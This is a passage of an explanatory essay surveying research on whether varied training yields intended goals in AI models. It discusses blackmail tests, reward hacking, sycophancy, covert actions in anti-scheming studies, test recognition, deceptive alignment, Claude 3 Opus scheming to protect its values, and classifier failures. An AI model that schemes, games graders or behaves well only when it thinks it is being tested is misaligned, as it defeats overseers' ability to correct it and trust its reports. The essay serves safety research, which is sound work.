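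However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, even though the unrewritten responses also advised users on ethical dilemmas. The rewriting may have improved the explanations, the advice itself or both.

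The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as did Claude Opus 4.5. All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues write that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

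### Rewarding traits

OpenAI has tried rewarding good traits directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

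In another version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. This model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. If one domain is enough, good behaviour may transfer without training on many unfamiliar contexts. However, the other 95% of the model's training was the usual mixture, so its training as a whole was not narrow.

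Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the conversations from all the domains but rewarded the model for ordinary helpfulness. None of the ten tests they examined improved significantly, whereas seven had improved when they rewarded the traits. Varied situations made no measurable difference until the reward distinguished good conduct from helpful conduct. Similarly, agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels learned little about the coin while it stayed in the same place.

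It is less clear that the model acquired a single underlying aim. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests were correlated more than chance would produce, but only weakly (0.107 on average), so a model can evidently be good in one respect and poor in another.

The training may also make good behaviour harder to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and then measured their broader alignment. On one general test, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that any kind of reinforcement learning might have produced some of this resistance.

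### What happens when the examples disagree with the principle?

Results from outside the large developers are less favourable to training on principles. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied midtraining, an additional stage after pretraining in which a model is trained on documents about how it should behave. The researchers invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter, which never mentions cost. Under the charter, a voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year, with further rules to settle ties. They trained other models on documents about dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew.

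The team then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive to adopt. In test cases where the motives conflicted, the models trained earlier on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Training on a description of a motive can therefore determine which motive a model follows when the fine-tuning examples fit both.

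But a few examples can override the description. When the team changed 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) to favour profit, the models that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. With the roles reversed, profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. In CoinRun, 2% of levels were also enough to change what agents pursued, but that change corrected an error, while this one replaced the motive that the developer had wanted. Routine questions would not have revealed it, because the charter models described and endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the conflicting examples.

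Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In this experiment, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Every model learned those five, whether or not it had read about the charter. For the other two, reading about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The benefit was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them. In a second experiment with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

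These tests are harder in one way than the hypothesis requires, because the models had to remember rules they could not have re-derived from a purpose. A learner that knew a society's norms were meant to make people happy could derive a new norm, but it could not work out that the lower registry rank breaks a final tie just from knowing that a charter is meant to ensure fairness.

The training method mattered too. With supervised fine-tuning, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% in one model, but with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%. When the model reasoned first, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Most of the experiments used a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect the large developers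 to have better methods than those the study could reproduce.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, also reports a negative result. It compares three copies of one model. The first was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose good actions, the second on as much text about AIs choosing bad ones, and the third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On questions close to the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. In most chat tests, the first two copies did about equally well, and neither did worse than the third. In agentic tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

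The documents' effect therefore faded as the tests became less like them. Stories about bad AIs often helped as much as stories about good ones, so the researchers suggest that the documents may have worked by making alignment more prominent. If so, the model learned little from what the AIs in the stories did or why they did it.

Some of the disagreement with Anthropic's results may come from the training that followed the documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained a small model to show compassion for animals, using either documents or questions with example answers. Training on documents led to a score of 77% on the paper's test, compared with 40% for questions and answers, although the documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. This advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. In Anthropic's experiment,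 the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it kept supporting what the documents had taught. The later training in the other two experiments, OpenAI's and Brazilek and Tidmarsh's, did not provide this support.

### How far does behaviour spread?

Researchers have studied the spread of bad behaviour more closely than the spread of good behaviour, partly because it is easy to produce. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some researchers explain this as the model adopting an evil persona, which would mean that narrow training had changed the model in a general way.

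Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the change is more local. They recorded the activations of the original model, before the harmful fine-tuning, on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts. If a is the list of activations for a test prompt and c is the average over the training prompts, the distance between them is

d = 1 − a·c/(‖a‖‖c‖)

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts produced less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A developer could therefore estimate in advance where the harm would spread.

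The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as computer code with the same meaning, the rate of misalignment was 52.5% lower on average across the models and datasets where they compared the two formats. A model that had extracted a general aim from the data should have depended less on the format.

The correlation has some weaknesses. Li and colleagues grouped prompts at similar distances and averaged their scores, which hides differences between individual prompts. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for harmful answers. The fourth, insecure code, did not have this problem and showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues did not measure whether good behaviour fades with distance in the same way, though OpenAI's midtraining result suggests that it can.

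Other studies question how well researchers measure emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models had seemed to recover rapidly when fine-tuned on good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared when the team controlled for response length. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. Researchers who rely on a single "alignment" score can therefore mistake changes in several separate behaviours for the spread of one general disposition.

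Safety classifiers, which read a model's conversations and flag harmful ones, have trouble with unfamiliar cases too. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on seven kinds of failure excluded from their training data. The classifiers caught only 39% of cases on average.

Consistency training is meant to carry behaviour across contexts by making a model respond similarly to related prompts. For example, a developer can take the model's answer to a neutrally worded question and train the model to give the same answer when the user hints at a preferred one. The method doesn't require correct answers, so it can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

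In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. They had produced the sycophantic models by training on arithmetic examples in which the user's answer was always correct and the assistant confirmed it. Confirming correct answers and agreeing with the user scored the same on these examples, so the models could learn to simply agree.

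Some of the methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the one the model is most confident in. Africa and Mani prove that this increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and it is always more confident in those. The highest-scoring of three answers will then be sycophantic unless all three are honest, which raises the rate to 1 − 0.4³ = 94%. In their experiments, though, most of the effects seemed to come from training the model on its own output, and less from how the methods selected that output. They expect consistency training to remove misbehaviour that changes easily with the prompt and to strengthen misbehaviour that is already stable. A proxy that an agent has learned to apply everywhere would be stable in this sense.

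### When the model recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to recall and reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

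The team ran 26 tests, covering more than 180 environments, that were unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This is some of the strongest evidence that training on principles transfers to new situations, and because Apollo was involved, it depends less on a developer's own account. However, further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded.

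The models' written reasoning also often mentioned that they might be in an alignment test. The team found causal evidence that this belief reduced covert actions and its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement. Suppose o3 acted covertly 13% of the time when it thought a situation was real, and never when it recognised a test. If training's only effect was to raise recognition from 0% to 97% of cases, the measured rate would fall from 13% to 0.13 × 0.03 ≈ 0.4%, but o3's behaviour in real use would not change. Recognition probably did not rise that far, but a smaller rise would still exaggerate the benefit.

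The same doubt applies to the midtraining experiments. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about AI alignment might make models better at noticing alignment tests without making them better behaved. Anthropic's main experiments used models that had finished pretraining before the blackmail scenario became public, so the models could not have read about it. They might still have recognised that the situation was artificial.

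A model can detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on the activations of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the Sokoban probes, this alone doesn't show that the models use the information.

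Test recognition is difficult to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test recognition was significant, so a model that seems unaware by one measure may be aware by another. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that the effect of test recognition depends on the kind of test a model thinks it is taking, and that a model is more likely to comply with a request if it believes someone is testing its capabilities. Removing every mention of tests from a model's reasoning could therefore combine opposing effects.

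During varied safety training, a model that can recognise tests could learn the proxy objective "behave well when this looks like a test". This objective agrees with the intended one in every training scenario that the model can tell is artificial, so adding thousands more such scenarios would not correct it, however different their subjects and tools. Training would need to include scenarios that the model takes to be real, which developers can do only if they can make scenarios that the model can't tell from ordinary use.

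## Which objective would a general procedure serve?

A learner might not pursue R even after it has acquired value compilation. Ruthenis concedes that gradient starvation would return at the level of value compilation, because training stops correcting the compiled goal once that goal scores well in new societies.

### How starvation returns

Suppose a learner has such a procedure but still fails in 20 of every 100 new societies. In 19, it misunderstands the local customs. In the other, it understands the customs perfectly but seeks approval where approval and happiness require different actions. Improving the learner's understanding would prevent 19 times as many failures as changing its goal. Even if training removes all 19 of those errors, only one failure in 100 societies remains to train the learner to pursue happiness instead of approval.

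Ruthenis still expects more varied training to bring the goal closer to R. His example is Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which went to the corner instead of the cheese. He thinks that with varied enough training, the agent would pursue the cheese itself, and could even work out what counts as cheese in a non-Euclidean labyrinth containing alien cheese.

Ruthenis also thinks that an agent's growing ability exposes errors in its goal. An agent that plans poorly may win approval mostly by making people happy, while a better planner may discover that flattery works just as well. The better planner's score on R then falls, so training has an error to correct again. He expects the agent's ability and its goal's closeness to R to rise in small alternating steps, until the agent understands its training well enough to score well whatever its goal is.

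He also argues that training ties the heuristic generator to R through use. An agent in the boat-racing game might like both winning races and steering in artful circles. When it uses its generator to find a faster way to win, the reward strengthens the generator and the habit of using it for racing, but neither is strengthened when it uses the generator to improve its circles. After many episodes, the agent has a powerful, general generator that it uses almost only to win races.

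Ruthenis's critic answered that a better generator helps with any goal, so an agent that improves its generator by racing can also get better at steering in circles. The critic also doubted that an agent could become very capable by learning only from the trainer's reward. It would need to learn from its own mistakes and from subgoals it had set itself, the critic argued, and it could then improve in ways the trainer didn't reward. Ruthenis said that if agents learn early in training to practise for their own purposes, he would have to rethink his model, probably in favour of shard theory.

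A compiled goal may also conflict with the behaviour that training rewarded. One commenter hoped that a model trained on examples of good human conduct would at least behave that way in familiar situations. Ruthenis disagreed, and gave the example of a person who feels alarm at rustling grass. Once they decide that the alarm is for avoiding attacks, they will ignore the rustling in a forest they know to be safe. An AI that had learned to keep humanity around might likewise treat this as one instance of a broader principle, and replace people with something that serves the principle better.

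### Why a high score doesn't reveal the goal

The critic mainly objected that a capable agent with some other goal, X, could work out what R rewards and score as well as an agent that wanted R. Ruthenis replied that such an agent would in effect have become an R-pursuer, and that it would stop pretending in fewer situations as training became more varied. The critic thought this missed the point, since an agent that serves R only as a means to X will drop R as soon as X no longer requires it.

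Variety may not shrink the set the way Ruthenis hopes. The agent would behave differently when it believes training can no longer affect it, and no real training episode is such a situation. Trainers can imitate one, but this works only if the agent can't tell the imitation from the real thing. Safety training has the same difficulty with models that recognise tests.

The critic also distinguished knowing R from wanting it. Each new context gives the agent evidence about R, but that evidence may only improve its world-model. An agent could know the exact code that computes its reward without adopting that reward as its goal. The language models in Baines and colleagues' experiment came close to this. After fine-tuning that included a few profit-seeking examples, they still described and endorsed the charter, but usually chose the cheapest crew.

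Hubinger and colleagues gave the general form of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, O, which its weights θ determine. If the system chooses the best policy π for O, training amounts to

θ* = argmax_θ E[R(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O(π | θ)]

The first expression contains the policy but not O. Training therefore distinguishes between objectives only by the behaviour they produce, so if two objectives produce the same behaviour throughout training, the reward can't favour one over the other.

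This can happen even when the training data contains enough information to tell the objectives apart. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The delay between the press and the reward is evidence that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward and training favours neither.

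More training contexts would help if the lamp sometimes had a switch as well, or if the button sometimes did nothing. The critic doubted that trainers could supply enough such cases, because possible situations are practically unlimited and designers would have to anticipate which unfamiliar ones a capable agent might bring about. Even if enough variety would eventually produce the intended goal, that might take a trillion episodes, while an agent might settle on a proxy during the first million and learn to protect it. Under the regret theorems, designers don't need to list these cases by hand, but this applies only to levels that the adversary can generate.

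An agent could protect its goal by avoiding the experiences that would change it, or by interfering with its training more directly. Ruthenis agreed that a sufficiently advanced agent would do this at some point, but he expected training to have time to redirect the generator first, just as natural selection kept acting on humans during their long period as hunter-gatherers. Neither he nor his critic had a way to estimate how long the equivalent period would last for an AI.

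### Four procedures that could score well

If varied training produces a general procedure, we have to ask which objectives would let it score well. Hubinger and colleagues expect that after extensive training on diverse tasks, a system that performs optimally must have learned R, and they identify three ways this could happen. Training might build R into the system's own objective. The system might instead model R and have an objective that points to this model, so that it pursues whatever it takes R to be. Or it might model R without adopting it, and serve R only as a means to a different objective.

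The objective could also be to seek reward or to follow instructions. The XLand agents received a new goal in each task, so they could score well with a general procedure for serving whatever goal they received. Language model developers often aim for something similar, a model that follows its instructions in each context. The table compares four objectives that a general procedure could serve.

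| Purpose of the procedure | Why it scores well in training | Where its behaviour would differ |
|---|---|---|
| R itself, such as people's happiness | It finds what achieves R in each context | It pursues R even when nobody is scoring it |
| Following the instructions it receives | The instructions usually ask for what earns reward | It obeys an instruction even when breaking it would score higher |
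| Getting whatever the grader rewards | It finds out how each grader awards points | It exploits the grader's mistakes, and changes course if the grader changes |
| Some other goal, with a good score as a means | A good score keeps training from changing its goal | It stops serving R once it expects no further correction |

Hubinger and colleagues call the last of these deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a small grid. Training rewards a robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the trainer can change its goal only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, the trainer changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B on the remaining runs, it reaches B three times. With only one run after training, it would reach B once either way.

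This strategy makes sense only for an agent whose goal extends beyond the next change to its weights, since otherwise it would not care what it does afterwards. The agent must also know that training selects for a particular objective, have some idea what that objective is, and expect the threat of correction to end. Varied training could make an agent more likely to have some idea of the objective, because knowing what trainers tend to reward helps in unfamiliar tasks.

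Once an agent serves R purely as a means, its own goal has almost no effect on what it does in training. The reward then puts little pressure on that goal to change, and Hubinger and colleagues describe the goal as "crystallizing". This is a more complete form of the starvation that Ruthenis described, because a procedure with a good proxy still makes occasional errors that training can correct, while an agent that deliberately scores as well as possible makes none of those errors.

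### Might variety teach a model to seek the score?

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) argues that training one powerful model on many tasks could teach it to "play the training game". The model would try to look as good as possible to the people who grade it, and disregard what they intended whenever doing so earned more reward. She imagines a company that uses reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks such as programming, forecasting and games, with rewards based largely on human judgements.

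Her argument relies on the graders' mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained an AI in the 1400s and the AI had discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would probably have scored higher by concealing this than by reporting it. Modern graders also have blind spots, so a policy of looking honest and deceiving graders only when that raises its score would do better than consistent honesty. If the trainers somehow removed every opportunity to gain from deception, the two policies would score the same, and the reward still wouldn't favour honesty.

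In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra considers whether varied training would solve this. She agrees that gems of many colours would make an agent more likely to learn about gems than about yellow things. Graders with different politics and areas of knowledge might also make different mistakes, so a model that couldn't tell who was grading it would often do best by being honest.

But she doesn't expect variety to stop a model from recognising that people are training and grading it. The model could pick up clues about who is likely to grade the current episode, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everybody. Variety might even favour models that seek reward. In a narrow set of tasks, careful designers might ensure that a simple rule such as "be helpful, honest and harmless" always earns the most reward. In a varied set with many tricky episodes, simple rules will sometimes fail,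 and a model that works out how to maximise reward in each episode will probably do better. Its advantage grows with the share of episodes unlike anything it has seen.

Cotra's argument is close to Ruthenis's argument about memory, since both expect novelty to favour working things out over following stored rules. But Ruthenis expects the agent to work out what its heuristics were for, while Cotra expects it to work out what the grader will reward. In a new context, knowing what the grader will reward is more useful if the grader scores something that earlier graders did not. If every grader scores the same thing, an agent can do just as well by carrying its goal from one context to the next.

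Cotra adds that a model with a benevolent goal would have to play the training game too, or training would push it away from that goal. By the end of training, it would behave exactly like models with many other goals. A drive to help people would have earned reward early on, but so would curiosity, a drive to finish tasks quickly, and perhaps drives that people would not understand. Nothing in the later training data would make the drive to help people more likely than the others to become a lasting goal.

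Cotra deliberately built the scenario on strong assumptions, including that the company races ahead and takes only obvious safety measures, and she isn't confident in the conclusion. Some people expect models to be honest because telling the truth is simpler than maintaining a lie. In the *Appendices*, Cotra grants that this might matter if honesty earned almost as much reward as lying, but she expects the difference to be larger. Others suggest that a model would learn early on, while it is still easy to catch, that clever tricks are wrong, as children learn not to steal. She replies that before its reinforcement learning begins, a model already knows a great deal about the world, including how reinforcement learning works, so it may never resemble an impressionable child.

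The size of the difference in reward therefore matters, and it depends on how often graders make mistakes that a model can recognise. If such mistakes are rare, honesty and score-seeking receive nearly the same reward, and the outcome depends on which training reaches first.

### Which motives gain influence

Mallen and Shlegeris combined these possibilities into a single account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a model's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern can be a rule, such as "if you see litter ahead, pick it up", or a motive, such as seeking reward. One rough way to measure a pattern's influence is to remove it and see how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen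 it.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. Some of the tests contain mistakes. Suppose each task has ten tests, and in one task out of 20, one test accepts only wrong code. An agent that writes the code its developers wanted will pass 199 of 200 tests, while an agent that recognises the faulty test can pass all 200. The developers' intended motive is therefore slightly less fit, meaning it does slightly less to cause its own selection.

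Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could lead a model to the highest score in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected, for its own sake. A schemer wants something it can get only after training has selected it, such as long-term power, so it seeks high reward as a means to that end. An optimal kludge has several narrower motives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for getting high ratings from the scoring model, whose strengths happen to combine to produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

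Variety tends to work against the kludge. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent may have no narrow motive that fits but still know which actions would score well. Training then strengthens whichever motives lead to those actions. Fitness-seeking and scheming can lead to them in every environment, so they gain influence each time, while a narrow motive gains influence only in the environments it fits. The earlier argument that a batch of varied failures favours a general solution over separate patches therefore extends to motives.

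The argument works only if the incentives vary as well as the tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers use just a few kinds of reward function, such as a fixed scoring model and a set of tests. A kludge would then need only one motive for each kind, even if the agent trained on a million different programming problems. CoinRun had the same weakness, since its levels varied but the coin never moved.

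Developers also select among models by testing them before release. In an "honest test", they credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward accepts the offer, even if it expects the developers to correct it afterwards. A model that wants to stay in use would decline the offer to avoid discovery, as would a competent schemer. Such tests select against reward-seekers, but they may favour both models with good motives and models that are better at hiding bad ones.

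### Simplicity, speed and the order of learning

When several motives score equally well, which one the model learns depends on priors, or inductive biases, which are tendencies of the training method that don't come from the reward. Arguments about these priors support different conclusions about which motive training would favour.

Simplicity seems to favour one broad motive over many narrow ones, because the broad motive may take fewer of the network's weights to represent. But it may not favour R over other broad motives. Hubinger and colleagues point out that far more objectives agree with R in training than are equivalent to it everywhere, so some of the objectives that match R only in training are probably simpler than R. For example, early humans would have needed an innate model of DNA to want to spread their genes, whereas food and pain were already part of their experience.

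An adversary might struggle to remove every proxy simpler than R. Suppose training reaches objectives with shorter descriptions first, and R takes n bits to describe. Up to 2ⁿ − 1 objectives have shorter descriptions, which is 1,023 if n is 10 and about a billion if n is 30. A single well-chosen situation can rule out many proxies, so training wouldn't need a billion situations. But this maximum grows exponentially with the complexity of R, and an objective such as human happiness may be very complex.

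Speed favours proxies more clearly. An agent that wants R has to work out, each time it acts, how each possible action would affect R. Training can save it this work by giving it proxies that already predict R well. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who wants only to spread its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child must realise that this would slightly reduce its chance of having children 20 years later, which takes much longer than acting on an aversion to pain.

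This creates a problem for the idea that complex training leads to R, because proxies save more work in more complex environments, and there are more of them to choose from. However, a proxy saves work only if its relation to R is fairly stable, and varied contexts can break that relation. Complexity and variety may therefore have opposite effects. Adding more detail to the same society may strengthen the proxy, while adding societies where it fails weakens it.

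By the same reasoning, a quick collection of habits has an advantage over both kinds of broad motive in Mallen and Shlegeris's model. A fitness-seeker also has an advantage over a schemer, which has to work out from a distant goal why a high score is useful. But the number of possible goals favours schemers, since many different long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme and only a few goals count as fitness-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest that a schemer that only seeks reward during training may eventually become a reward-seeker, because the parts of it that serve its original goal fall out of use.

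Training also tends to favour proxies at first. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts already do, so it tends to build components that help on their own before components that depend on many others. An agent can pursue a proxy if it knows how its actions affect the proxy, but to pursue R through that proxy it also needs to know how the proxy affects R. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect agents to become good at pursuing proxies before any of them starts to pursue R. An agent might come to understand its training while its goal is still a proxy.

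The developers' intended motive has an advantage in language models because companies describe it at length in documents such as Anthropic's constitution, and the models also learn from a great deal of human writing about good conduct. Mallen and Shlegeris think this could make the intended motive prominent enough to survive even if another motive scores slightly better, perhaps with a few minor motives covering the cases where the intended one scores badly. Baines and colleagues' results suggest this advantage is fragile, since a few contrary examples outweighed the documents.

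Nobody has measured the relative strength of these priors in a large model, so we can't make a prediction from them alone. But they do show that an argument for one motive is incomplete if it considers only simplicity or only speed.

### What current models show

Developers often find models collecting reward without doing the task as intended. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, lists seeking reward, seeking the appearance of success, scheming, and a kludge of narrower motives as possible explanations. More capable models would behave differently depending on which explanation is right. A reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, while a model with a kludge of motives that fitted its training environments would be unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

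Some evidence suggests that models' motives depend on context. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues taught to cheat on programming tasks still behaved well in chat-like tests after safety training. Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts related to that subject, schemed to protect its own long-term harmlessness in others, and rarely schemed otherwise. They warn against assuming that a scheming model must have one long-term goal in every context, though Claude 3 Opus may have cared about both throughout. Neither model behaved as we would expect if a single compiled goal governed everything it did.

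Models also fall well short of the highest possible reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the tricks that would have increased their reward, and so stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. An agent that systematically looked for whatever its grader rewards would presumably have found more of these tricks. This is evidence against thorough reward-seeking in those models, but longer reinforcement learning may weaken it by giving models more chances to discover the tricks.

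In the *Appendices*, Cotra describes a kind of experiment that would change her mind, in which researchers show that a model can recognise the colour red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Repeated successes would show that the researchers understood how training falls short of the highest reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar in mazes, where agents kept pursuing a proxy even though a small share of the levels rewarded only R. But Cotra discounts experiments on models that, like these agents, don't know they are being trained. In 2022, she thought no existing model understood its situation well enough to play the training game. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was mentioning in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

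It matters which motive a model has because some are more dangerous than others. A prediction in the discussion under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is that a fitness-seeker would more likely than not behave in use much as it did in training, and would want things more limited in scale and time. A schemer with bad goals would be close to the worst case. *From personas to intentions*, a proposal for a science of models' motivations, points out that training could improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its motivations.

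These accounts of selection all explain which motives training would strengthen, but in value compilation an agent also revises its motives by thinking about them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that these might be the main cause of an AI's motives. This follow-up also predicts that motives will keep changing during use, as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. An AI could then finish training with a kludge of narrow motives and merge them only later, when its developers were no longer scoring the result.
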